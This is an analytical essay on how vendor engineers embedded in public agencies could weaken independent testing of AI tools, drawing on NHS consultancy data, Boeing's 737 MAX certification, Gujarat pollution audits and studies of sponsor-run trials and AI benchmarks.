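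Oregon was short of skilled people before Oracle's consultants arrived. It had created mostly temporary posts for the exchange, and good candidates kept looking for permanent ones, so managers filled the gaps with contractors. The state became more dependent on vendors, although officials had hoped that doing without an integrator would make it less so. In early 2014, Oracle withdrew 100 developers while the site was still unfinished.

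Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in their 2023 book *The Big Con* that such dependence is a general result of hiring consultants. Organisations learn by doing, they say, so a government that pays others to plan and manage its work gradually forgets how to do it. It then needs consultants for the next project and is less able to judge what they deliver. They also argue that consulting firms profit from an appearance of expertise that often exceeds the value they add.

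If they are right, embedded engineers could weaken an agency's evaluation even if they never interfere with a test. Suppose a vendor's engineer assembles the test data for a benefits tool for three years, while the two civil servants who used to do it move to other jobs. Even if the engineer does it fairly every time, nobody at the agency will know which difficult cases belong in the data when the contract comes up for renewal. A regional data chief in the NHS had the same worry, and thought hospitals relied too much on suppliers' skills.

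### What hospital accounts show

Some of the best statistical evidence comes from English hospitals, which record their spending on consultants in their annual accounts. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, in *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, followed almost all of England's acute hospital trusts (between 120 and 128) from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants. The study measured efficiency mainly with an index that compares a trust's spending on its mix of treatments with the national average for the same mix. A trust that scores 110 spends 10% more than average, so a higher score means lower efficiency.

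The researchers used a regression to estimate how costs changed with consulting spending, controlling for each trust's size, patient numbers, teaching status, location, efficiency in the previous year and other factors. Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. Each extra £100,000 spent on consultants was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the index and, on a second measure based on spending per bed, about £880 in additional costs. For the average trust, the second estimate amounts to about £10,600 a year on top of the consultants' fees.

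The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Trusts in the sample spent about £325 million each in 2012/13, so 0.1 points on the index, a tenth of one per cent, would be about £300,000 rather than £880. The study is better evidence that consulting and higher costs went together than of how large the extra costs were.

One objection is that struggling hospitals hire more consultants. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to rule this out. They controlled for earlier efficiency. They also found that consulting spending in one year was associated with lower efficiency in the next, and a separate test showed no sign that inefficiency predicted spending. These checks help, but they cannot rule out that hospitals hired consultants because of information missing from the data. For example, a trust that expects a bad year because a ward must close may hire consultants beforehand, and its costs would then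 rise with or without their advice.

The team's later work gives the objection more support. In *Beyond hollowing out* (2023), Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues studied about 125 trusts a year over six years to find out what leads hospitals to hire consultants. They included the cost index only as a control, but in several models trusts with higher costs later spent significantly more on consultants. Four of those models imply that a trust 10 points higher on the index spent about 16% to 19% more. Other models in the study showed no significant link, so the direction of cause remains open.

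*Beyond hollowing out* mainly tested whether consultants replace an organisation's own managers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found no significant fall in the share of managers among hospital staff when consulting spending rose. They concluded that managers are usually the ones who hire consultants and tend to use them as extra help. They also found some evidence that hospital trusts with more managers spent more on consultants.

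This is only weak evidence against a simple version of Mazzucato and Collington's argument. Managers made up only 2.2% of the average trust's staff. The study's best estimate was that nearly tripling consulting spending would lower that share by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The true effect could therefore be a large fall, no change or a rise. The study also counted managers without measuring what they knew, so it could not show whether those who stayed had gradually lost the ability to check a supplier's figures.

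There is some statistical evidence that dependence on consultants grows. *The management consultancy effect* (2021), another analysis of four years of NHS data, found that hospitals' use of consultants was associated with higher demand for them later and, again, with lower efficiency. This fits the argument in *The Big Con*, although a hospital might also keep hiring consultants because its original problem persists.

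All of this evidence concerns management consultants, who advise on strategy, organisation and operations. An engineer who builds and repairs a company's software does different work. The studies also measured hospitals' costs rather than their ability to test what they bought. They make it plausible that outside staff could erode an agency's skill at evaluation, but they don't show that this happens.

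Some of the difficulties also apply to embedded engineers. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi (2025), in *Rethinking the Governance of External Consultancy in the Public Sector*, point to joint work by clients and consultants, commercial secrecy, and incentives to sell more. When a vendor's engineer and a civil servant build a tool together, it is likewise hard to tell who caused a fault, and both may prefer not to investigate closely.

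### In-house consultants

*Beyond hollowing out* found that hospital trusts spent less on consultants when more of their own managers did planning, analysis and change management, which overlap with consultants' work. About 16% of managers in the average trust had these roles. The results imply that a trust with 21% would spend roughly 19% less on consultants. These managers may have been able to do the work themselves or recognise when a consultant's proposal was unnecessary, but they may also have been protecting their own jobs.

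In 2026 the same researchers produced the first national study of in-house consulting teams in the NHS, according to the University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy*. They found teams at trust, regional and national level working on analysis, strategy and service redesign. Managers often did not know these teams existed, so some bought outside help that a neighbouring part of the NHS could have provided. The researchers are now supporting a network to connect the teams. The university says in-house teams give better value than many outside firms, but its summary includes no measured savings.

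A similar arrangement could help agencies that test AI. A small agency may not be able to keep a specialist in model evaluation busy all year, but ten agencies could share a team of five and send two of them wherever a vendor's engineers were preparing a launch. The team would also see the same product at several agencies, an advantage vendors usually have over each customer. Oregon's experience suggests that the team would need access to the vendor's raw test results, and that an agency's director should have to respond in writing before going ahead against the team's advice.

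## Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American-made aircraft before anyone can sell or use it in the United States. It lets certain Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a Boeing design meet its rules, whereas Oregon's outside reviewer had no authority over the project it criticised.

An embedded AI engineer may influence an agency's evaluators, but these Boeing employees are the evaluators, so delegated certification is an extreme case. It is milder in one respect, because the FAA does not buy the aircraft and so has no program office that needs the product to succeed.

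Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board and led to several investigations of this arrangement. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, often in harsh language, but it quotes many of Boeing's internal documents.

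### Who appoints the evaluators and who pays them

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization program, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorises a company, and a company as experienced as Boeing appoints and manages the people who do the work. While developing the MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives". It paid and supervised them, although their job was to represent the FAA.

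The manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the rules, and either the FAA or a representative then determines whether it does. The FAA issues the certificate for the design, remains responsible for its safety, and chooses what to delegate. It is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety, but in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

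After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), said the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including only 24 engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had more than 60 representatives for every FAA engineer in the office, though the representatives worked on all Boeing aircraft, not just the MAX.

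Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists a stream of questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that these layers kept representatives from freely communicating their concerns. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that appointees under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

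### MCAS, from first design to two crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

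Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in its MCAS software, and federal guidance allowed four seconds for them to respond. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". A fault may be only a nuisance if pilots always correct it within four seconds, but after ten they may be unable to recover the aircraft, so the test should have made Boeing reconsider how dangerous MCAS was. Boeing never classified the software as critical to safety. That classification would have drawn closer attention from the FAA.

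In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to refer to MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed-trim system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing later told the House committee that the group had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, that name was reserved for internal use. The label mattered because the FAA was supposed to review new features itself rather than delegate them to Boeing.

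In March 2016 the program's leaders gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed so that the MAX would meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the change and the request.

In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing (32%). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS but later delegated those too. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

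On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The next day a different crew, who did not know this, took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they crashed. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, MCAS activated four times.

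### What three FAA offices knew

The FAA's pilot-training officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual without knowing that Boeing had made the software more powerful. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not know either. It had delegated the certification of MCAS, and Boeing failed to update the plans it had filed with the office. Both offices learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

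A third office, the FAA's Seattle certification office, knew about the redesign. Its test pilots had taken part in flights that the redesign affected, but they didn't tell the other two offices. More candid Boeing employees could have informed those offices, but so could the FAA's own staff. The House committee blamed the lack of any central authority over the whole certification.

The joint review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). In February 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports.

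A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical. Boeing had certified the MAX as a variant of a 1967 aircraft, and critics thought this had let the plane escape a full review. The experts the committee consulted said that an application for a new type would not have brought closer scrutiny or produced a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new type would have had to meet modern rules on crew warnings.

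### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

Boeing's representatives noticed some of the dangers years before the crashes. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble keeping the aircraft in balance when MCAS activated repeatedly, and a representative asked whether airline pilots could cope. Boeing decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.

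The House committee found that neither concern reached the FAA. Several representatives also knew about the ten-second simulator test and did not report it. In 2017 another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose warning for disagreeing sensors did not work, and did not tell the FAA. In some of these cases, staying silent broke no rule, because representatives did not have to report concerns about a design that appeared to comply.

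These cases show the value of using a vendor's staff. The representatives worked closely enough with the design to ask the right questions, at a time when many FAA engineers barely knew what MCAS did. But the Boeing colleagues who answered those questions had a schedule to keep. An engineer whom an AI company embeds in an agency could likewise see a fault before anyone else but have no duty to tell the agency's testers.

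Working for the FAA did not guarantee independence from Boeing. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. It attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture.

### Surveys of pressure

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. According to the House committee, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's list of findings uses stronger wording, saying that 39% "had experienced" such pressure. Bloomberg notes that the survey covered people working on a range of airliners.

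According to a Wall Street Journal report on the same survey, copied on a pilots' forum under the title *From WSJ*, 15% of respondents had faced such pressure "several times" or "frequently", so many of the 39% had probably faced it only rarely. Respondents named workload and schedule as important causes. Two former leaders of the MAX program told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

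The figures were higher in 2019, when 44% reported undue pressure from management and 37% feared retaliation if they spoke up, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. The two crashes may have made people more willing to complain. About 60% of recipients replied, which is high for this kind of survey (Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*). The share of all recipients who felt pressure could therefore range from about 26%, if none of those who didn't reply felt it, to about 66%, if all of them did.

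The FAA did its own survey in 2021, and 35% of the Boeing employees in it raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence (Levin, *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*). A year later, 49% of the engineers in another Boeing survey said interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% said it had worsened. None of these surveys measured how often a representative approved something unsafe.

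FAA staff felt pressure too. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety organisation, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the organisation's 7,147 staff replied, so unhappy staff may be overrepresented, but Boeing evidently could put pressure on people it did not employ.

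The FAA also proposed a $1.07 million penalty over how Boeing had organised this work, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The agency alleged that employees in two units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between 2017 and 2019, and that Boeing had put undue pressure on representatives or interfered with them. The engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), said that two representatives had received damaging performance reviews after they resisted pressure from the company.

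### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do this work itself. It would need 500 more specialists to replace even a third of Boeing's representatives, and it would have to hire many of them from the companies it regulates. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best and aircraft have become more complex. Delegation also lets a regulator save its scarce experts for the questions with the greatest safety risk, provided it recognises which questions those are.

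Defenders of the system also point to its safety record. U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. In the two decades before the Lion Air crash, deaths per passenger in the United States fell by 95%.

That record is remarkable, but it is weak evidence for the current form of delegation. Company-run appointments took full effect only in 2009, so many of the aircraft then in service must have been certified under the older system. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control could also have reduced deaths. The record also covers only American airlines, so it excludes the 346 people who died on Indonesian and Ethiopian flights.

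### New limits after 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects as representatives, and it prohibits the manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with their work. It also generally bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. For MCAS, that would have meant checking the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds.

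Such an assumption can be hard to check independently. While recertifying the MAX, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests. This is closer to what an embedded engineer might do, because the evaluator ran the test and the vendor influenced it from within.

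The DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that better rules would be enough. Its report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, said it was not clear that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's representatives. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

The act also led to an expert panel review, which the FAA published in 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Representatives still questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to handle allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories.

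### The return of Boeing's powers

Boeing's representatives could also issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA took this power away for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. That September the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors.

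The FAA (2026) restored Boeing's power to issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. It said eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and that inspectors would now have more time to look for faults earlier in production. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency wanted to be "more collaborative" without softening its requirements (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

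Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the two sets of inspectors, because a general change in production quality would affect both. But the FAA gave no figures when it announced the result, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the government's inspectors would be back the following week. Boeing's inspectors may be less careful now that the two groups no longer alternate. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft. MCAS was part of the approved design, so even a perfect final inspection would not have stopped it.

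The FAA now appears to do more of the difficult work of evaluating designs. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and the crew's warning system. The review took almost a decade, partly because Boeing had to redesign the engine's anti-ice system. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the larger MAX 10's certification in October triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

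## Experiments and statistics on evaluators who depend on the party they assess

Boeing's surveys could show only how many of its certification staff felt pressure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists directly measured false approvals by auditors whom industrial plants hired and paid to report on the plants' pollution. These false reports are much easier to detect than a poor judgment about an aircraft's design, because a second team can measure a plant's pollution again a few days later.

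### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator.

As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking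 all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested another arrangement. The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

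Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. An invented reading just below the limit presumably attracts less attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

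The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. When the same audit firm worked under both systems at the same time, it was 18 percentage points less likely under the new one to report that a reading met the limit. Lack of skill can't explain that difference, because the firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when the plant no longer chose and paid them.

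Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to clean up even when its auditor told the truth.

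Duflo and colleagues tested the new arrangement as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. Auditors' reported pollution levels rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The trial lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they checked. The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

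The trial concerns evaluators whom the assessed party chooses and pays. The closest equivalent in AI is an outside laboratory that a vendor hires to certify its product. A civil servant who tests a tool while working beside the vendor's engineer is in a different position, because the agency pays the civil servant whatever the result. The repeat checks would still be useful there, because if somebody outside the project reran a random fifth of the test cases, the agency could detect wrong results whether they came from a bribe, a friendship or an honest mistake.

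### What a lenient test does to the tools an agency accepts

The Gujarat figures also give a rough idea of how lenient dependent evaluators can be. About 44% of readings at plants under the old system were actually above the limit. Assuming auditors never failed a reading within the limit, they passed about 65% of those above it. Under the new system, they passed about 14%.

Suppose that vendors offer public agencies 100 AI tools, of which 40 are inadequate, and that the agencies' tests pass 95% of the good tools and 10% of the inadequate ones. The agencies accept 57 good tools and four inadequate ones, so about 7% of the accepted tools are inadequate. If the tests become lenient and pass 40% of the inadequate tools, the agencies accept the same 57 good tools and 16 inadequate ones, and the share that is inadequate rises to about 22%. The agencies would see only that 73 tools had passed instead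 of 61, and might conclude that vendors' tools had improved.

Leniency does less harm when most products are good. If only ten of the 100 tools were inadequate, the same change would raise their share among accepted tools from about 1% to 4%. Careful testing therefore matters most for new kinds of product, and agencies are also most likely to want the vendor's engineers on site for these.

The engineers may also help good tools pass. Perhaps only 80% of good tools would pass without them, because agency staff connect some to the wrong database or misread the manual. If the engineers increase that to 95% while the pass rate for inadequate tools rises from 10% to 40%, the agencies approve nine more good tools and 12 more inadequate ones. That trade-off may be acceptable for software that books meeting rooms, but not for software that decides disability claims.

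### Designers who test their own violence-risk tools

Psychiatric hospitals and prisons use scoring tools to judge how likely a person is to commit violence. The tools' designers may earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and they also do some of the research on how well the tools work. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' studies of nine common tools with independent ones, using data on 30,165 people in 104 samples.

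Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool rated people who later offended as moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for people who did not offend. A ratio of 1 means the tool is useless. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones.

The difference is smaller in practice than the doubling suggests. If a tool flags half of the people who never offend, a ratio of 6.22 means it also flags about 86% of those who do, while a ratio of 3.08 means it flags about 75%. A hospital that relied on the designers' figure would expect to miss 14 of every 100 future offenders but would miss 25.

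The finding is based on only 12 samples from designers' studies. When the researchers moved people rated as moderate risk into the low-risk group, they found no clear gap. Translators often have a stake in the tool in their own country, so the researchers also tried counting them as designers. The gap then shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Designers may also get better results for legitimate reasons. They know the tool well, may train its users more carefully, and may test it on people like those they built it for. Singh and colleagues found that training and other signs of study quality did not account for the gap, but studies reported training for only about a third of the samples. After adjusting for offence type and for the age and ethnicity of the people assessed, the estimated effect was about as large but less certain. Designers might also be less willing to publish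 studies in which their tools do badly.

Earlier reviews disagreed about this bias. One found that studies by the tools' designers reported better results. Two others found no difference. One of these was by co-designers of two of the tools it covered, and the other was a master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools. Singh and colleagues objected to both on statistical grounds. They also noted that none of the 25 studies with a designer or translator among the authors disclosed that interest.

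### Education programs and developer-made tests

Research on school programs offers a better comparison, because developers and outsiders have sometimes evaluated the same product. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of research that has met quality standards. For the same program, studies conducted or funded by the developer typically found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did.

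An earlier version of the analysis covered 96 independent studies and 73 by developers, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Only 18 programs had both kinds of study, so the comparison within programs is based on a fairly small sample.

According to The Hechinger Report, Wolf suspects that developers often relabel a failed trial as a pilot and never publish it. Independent researchers usually have to report even disappointing results to the government or foundation that paid for the study. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold such results, but they could not count the missing studies directly because their data came from released ones.

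Developers can also change the result within a study. After random assignment, one developer dropped some pupils from the group that received its program. If struggling pupils leave that group but stay in the comparison group, the program will appear to raise average scores even if it has no effect.

Many developers write their own tests too. Cheung and Slavin studied 645 experiments and found effects roughly twice as large on measures the experimenters had made as on independent ones (abstract in Best Evidence Encyclopedia, *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, 2021). A developer's test may fairly measure what the program teaches, but the comparison pupils may never have studied that material. Effects were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, which is a reason to be cautious about AI pilots, where one vendor engineer works closely with one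 enthusiastic office.

A comparison within the same program rules out the possibility that developers study better products, but not the possibility that they deliver the program better. A company that sends its own trainers into ten schools may raise scores more than the program would in schools that have only the handbook. The developer's result is then accurate for a service that most buyers will not receive. An operational test supported by a vendor's best engineers has the same weakness.

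### Drug trials that companies pay for

Medicine has the most evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of research on drugs and medical devices, combined 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than studies with other funding to find the product effective, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. There was too little evidence on harmful side effects to establish whether the two groups differed.

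Poor methods do not seem to be the reason. The two groups were similar on most standard measures of quality, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, so reading only the conclusions would have given a more favorable picture than reading the data.

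Cochrane concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results and that the usual checks for bias cannot explain why. This causal claim is a little strong, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. A company may pay for large trials only when earlier work suggests that a drug will succeed. It may also compare the drug with a weak rival, even in a trial that follows every rule on blinding and randomisation. An agency that checks only whether a vendor's test followed the right procedure could miss a similarly weak comparison.

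### AI developers' own scores

Similar comparisons are difficult for AI because developers and outsiders seldom publish scores for the same model on the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a standard test, only one organisation had reported a score. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

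Such a difference need not favour the developer. Two honest teams can get different scores because they worded the questions differently or let the model write longer answers, and the threshold does not account for chance variation. Still, the figures show that a buyer who relies on a single published score takes a considerable risk.

The audit also found that developers disclosed less than outsiders about how they ran their tests. Across 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders gave on average 16.6% of the basic settings another team would need to repeat the test, and developers gave none. Both figures are low, and a repeat check like the one in Gujarat is almost impossible if nobody knows how the first measurement was made.

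Third-party evaluation is also scarce in the documents that accompany new models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, so readers may be unable to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the test conditions.

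Developers can also make a product look better by testing the alternative badly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than conventional methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had understated how well the conventional methods performed. An engineer in a benefits agency could make the same mistake by comparing a new AI tool with the clerks' output in a month when half the clerks were on leave. This could happen without dishonesty or payment to the tester, as long as the engineer had a say in choosing the comparison.

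Developers and outside evaluators sometimes differ mainly in what they choose to examine. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures had low priority unless they helped with adoption or compliance.

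Outsiders could not fully replace the developers, because only the developers had reliable information about training data, costs and the people who moderate content. Some of the study's authors had contributed to models or evaluations that it covered. Unlike the designers of the violence-risk tools, they disclosed their involvement.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) separates evaluation into in-house, contracted and independent work, and argues that debates about AI safety neglect the independent kind. But even independent evaluators need the developer's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. So an evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still have a reason to be lenient.

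A public agency has more leverage than an academic researcher because it can require access for its testers as a condition of purchase. It has to set that condition before it signs, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency's contract for its hazard-planning tool showed.

### Money, rotation and a desk nearby

The Gujarat, education and drug studies all concern evaluations that the interested party conducted or paid for. The designers of violence-risk tools had money and reputation at stake. None of these studies examined an agency that pays its own evaluators while the vendor's employee only works beside them, so their effect sizes should not be applied to embedded engineers.

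*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a study of 409 medical trials with at least some industry funding, comes closer to separating the effect of industry staff from that of industry money. Of the 329 trials with an author from industry, 91.5% favoured the sponsor's product, against 78.8% of the 80 trials without one. The difference was smaller when only industry staff analysed the data, 92.7% against 87.4%, and could easily be due to chance.

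The presence of company authors may not have caused the more favourable results. Trials funded only by industry, which are probably more likely to have company authors, also favoured the product more often than trials with mixed funding. Companies may also assign their staff to the most promising drugs. Because an author helps to write the report, the finding is more relevant to an embedded engineer who drafts the test summary for an official to sign than to one who only repairs data links.

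Some researchers argue that closeness itself biases evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat trial is partial evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since the same audit firms became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, and the random assignment will often have sent them to unfamiliar plants. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who have shared an office for two years.

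False audit reports were common in Gujarat even though the state limited a firm to three years of auditing the same plant. Each new auditor presumably had the same reason as the last to please the plant. Rotation, the usual remedy for excessive familiarity, cannot fix a problem that comes from who pays the auditor, though it might still help where the problem is friendship.

Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors in testimony on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation has a drawback when a client's books take a long time to learn, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should then stay with the client for more than a year. The same is probably true of complex AI systems. A tester who leaves after a year takes along the knowledge of which handwritten forms the tool misreads,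 and the successor may have to ask the vendor's engineer.

Developers inflated their results in several ways that do not depend on paying the evaluator. A vendor's engineer can suggest a measure that suits the product, leave difficult cases out of the data or set up a weak comparison, and a well-meaning civil servant may accept all three. It is harder for the engineer to suppress a bad result, because the agency owns the report. The most plausible lesson for embedding therefore concerns who designs the test. The idea that testers lower their standards because they like the engineer has much less support.

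Bank supervision could provide better evidence of the social influence that Kwak describes, because some examiners work full-time inside a large bank but are employees of the regulator. A comparison of resident and visiting examiners would have to account for bank size and complexity, because regulators station examiners in the largest and most complicated banks.

An agency with AI tools to test could run a cleaner experiment. Suppose it planted errors in 50 of 500 summaries of disability claims and gave the full set to 40 equally paid testers. Half of the testers, chosen at random, would first spend two months working beside the vendor's engineer. If they reported 30 of the errors on average and the others reported 40, money could not explain the gap. The testers who had worked with the engineer might instead report 45, because the engineer had taught them where the tool tends to fail. The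 agency could distinguish leniency from ignorance by privately asking each tester which summaries looked wrong and comparing the answers with the tester's official report.
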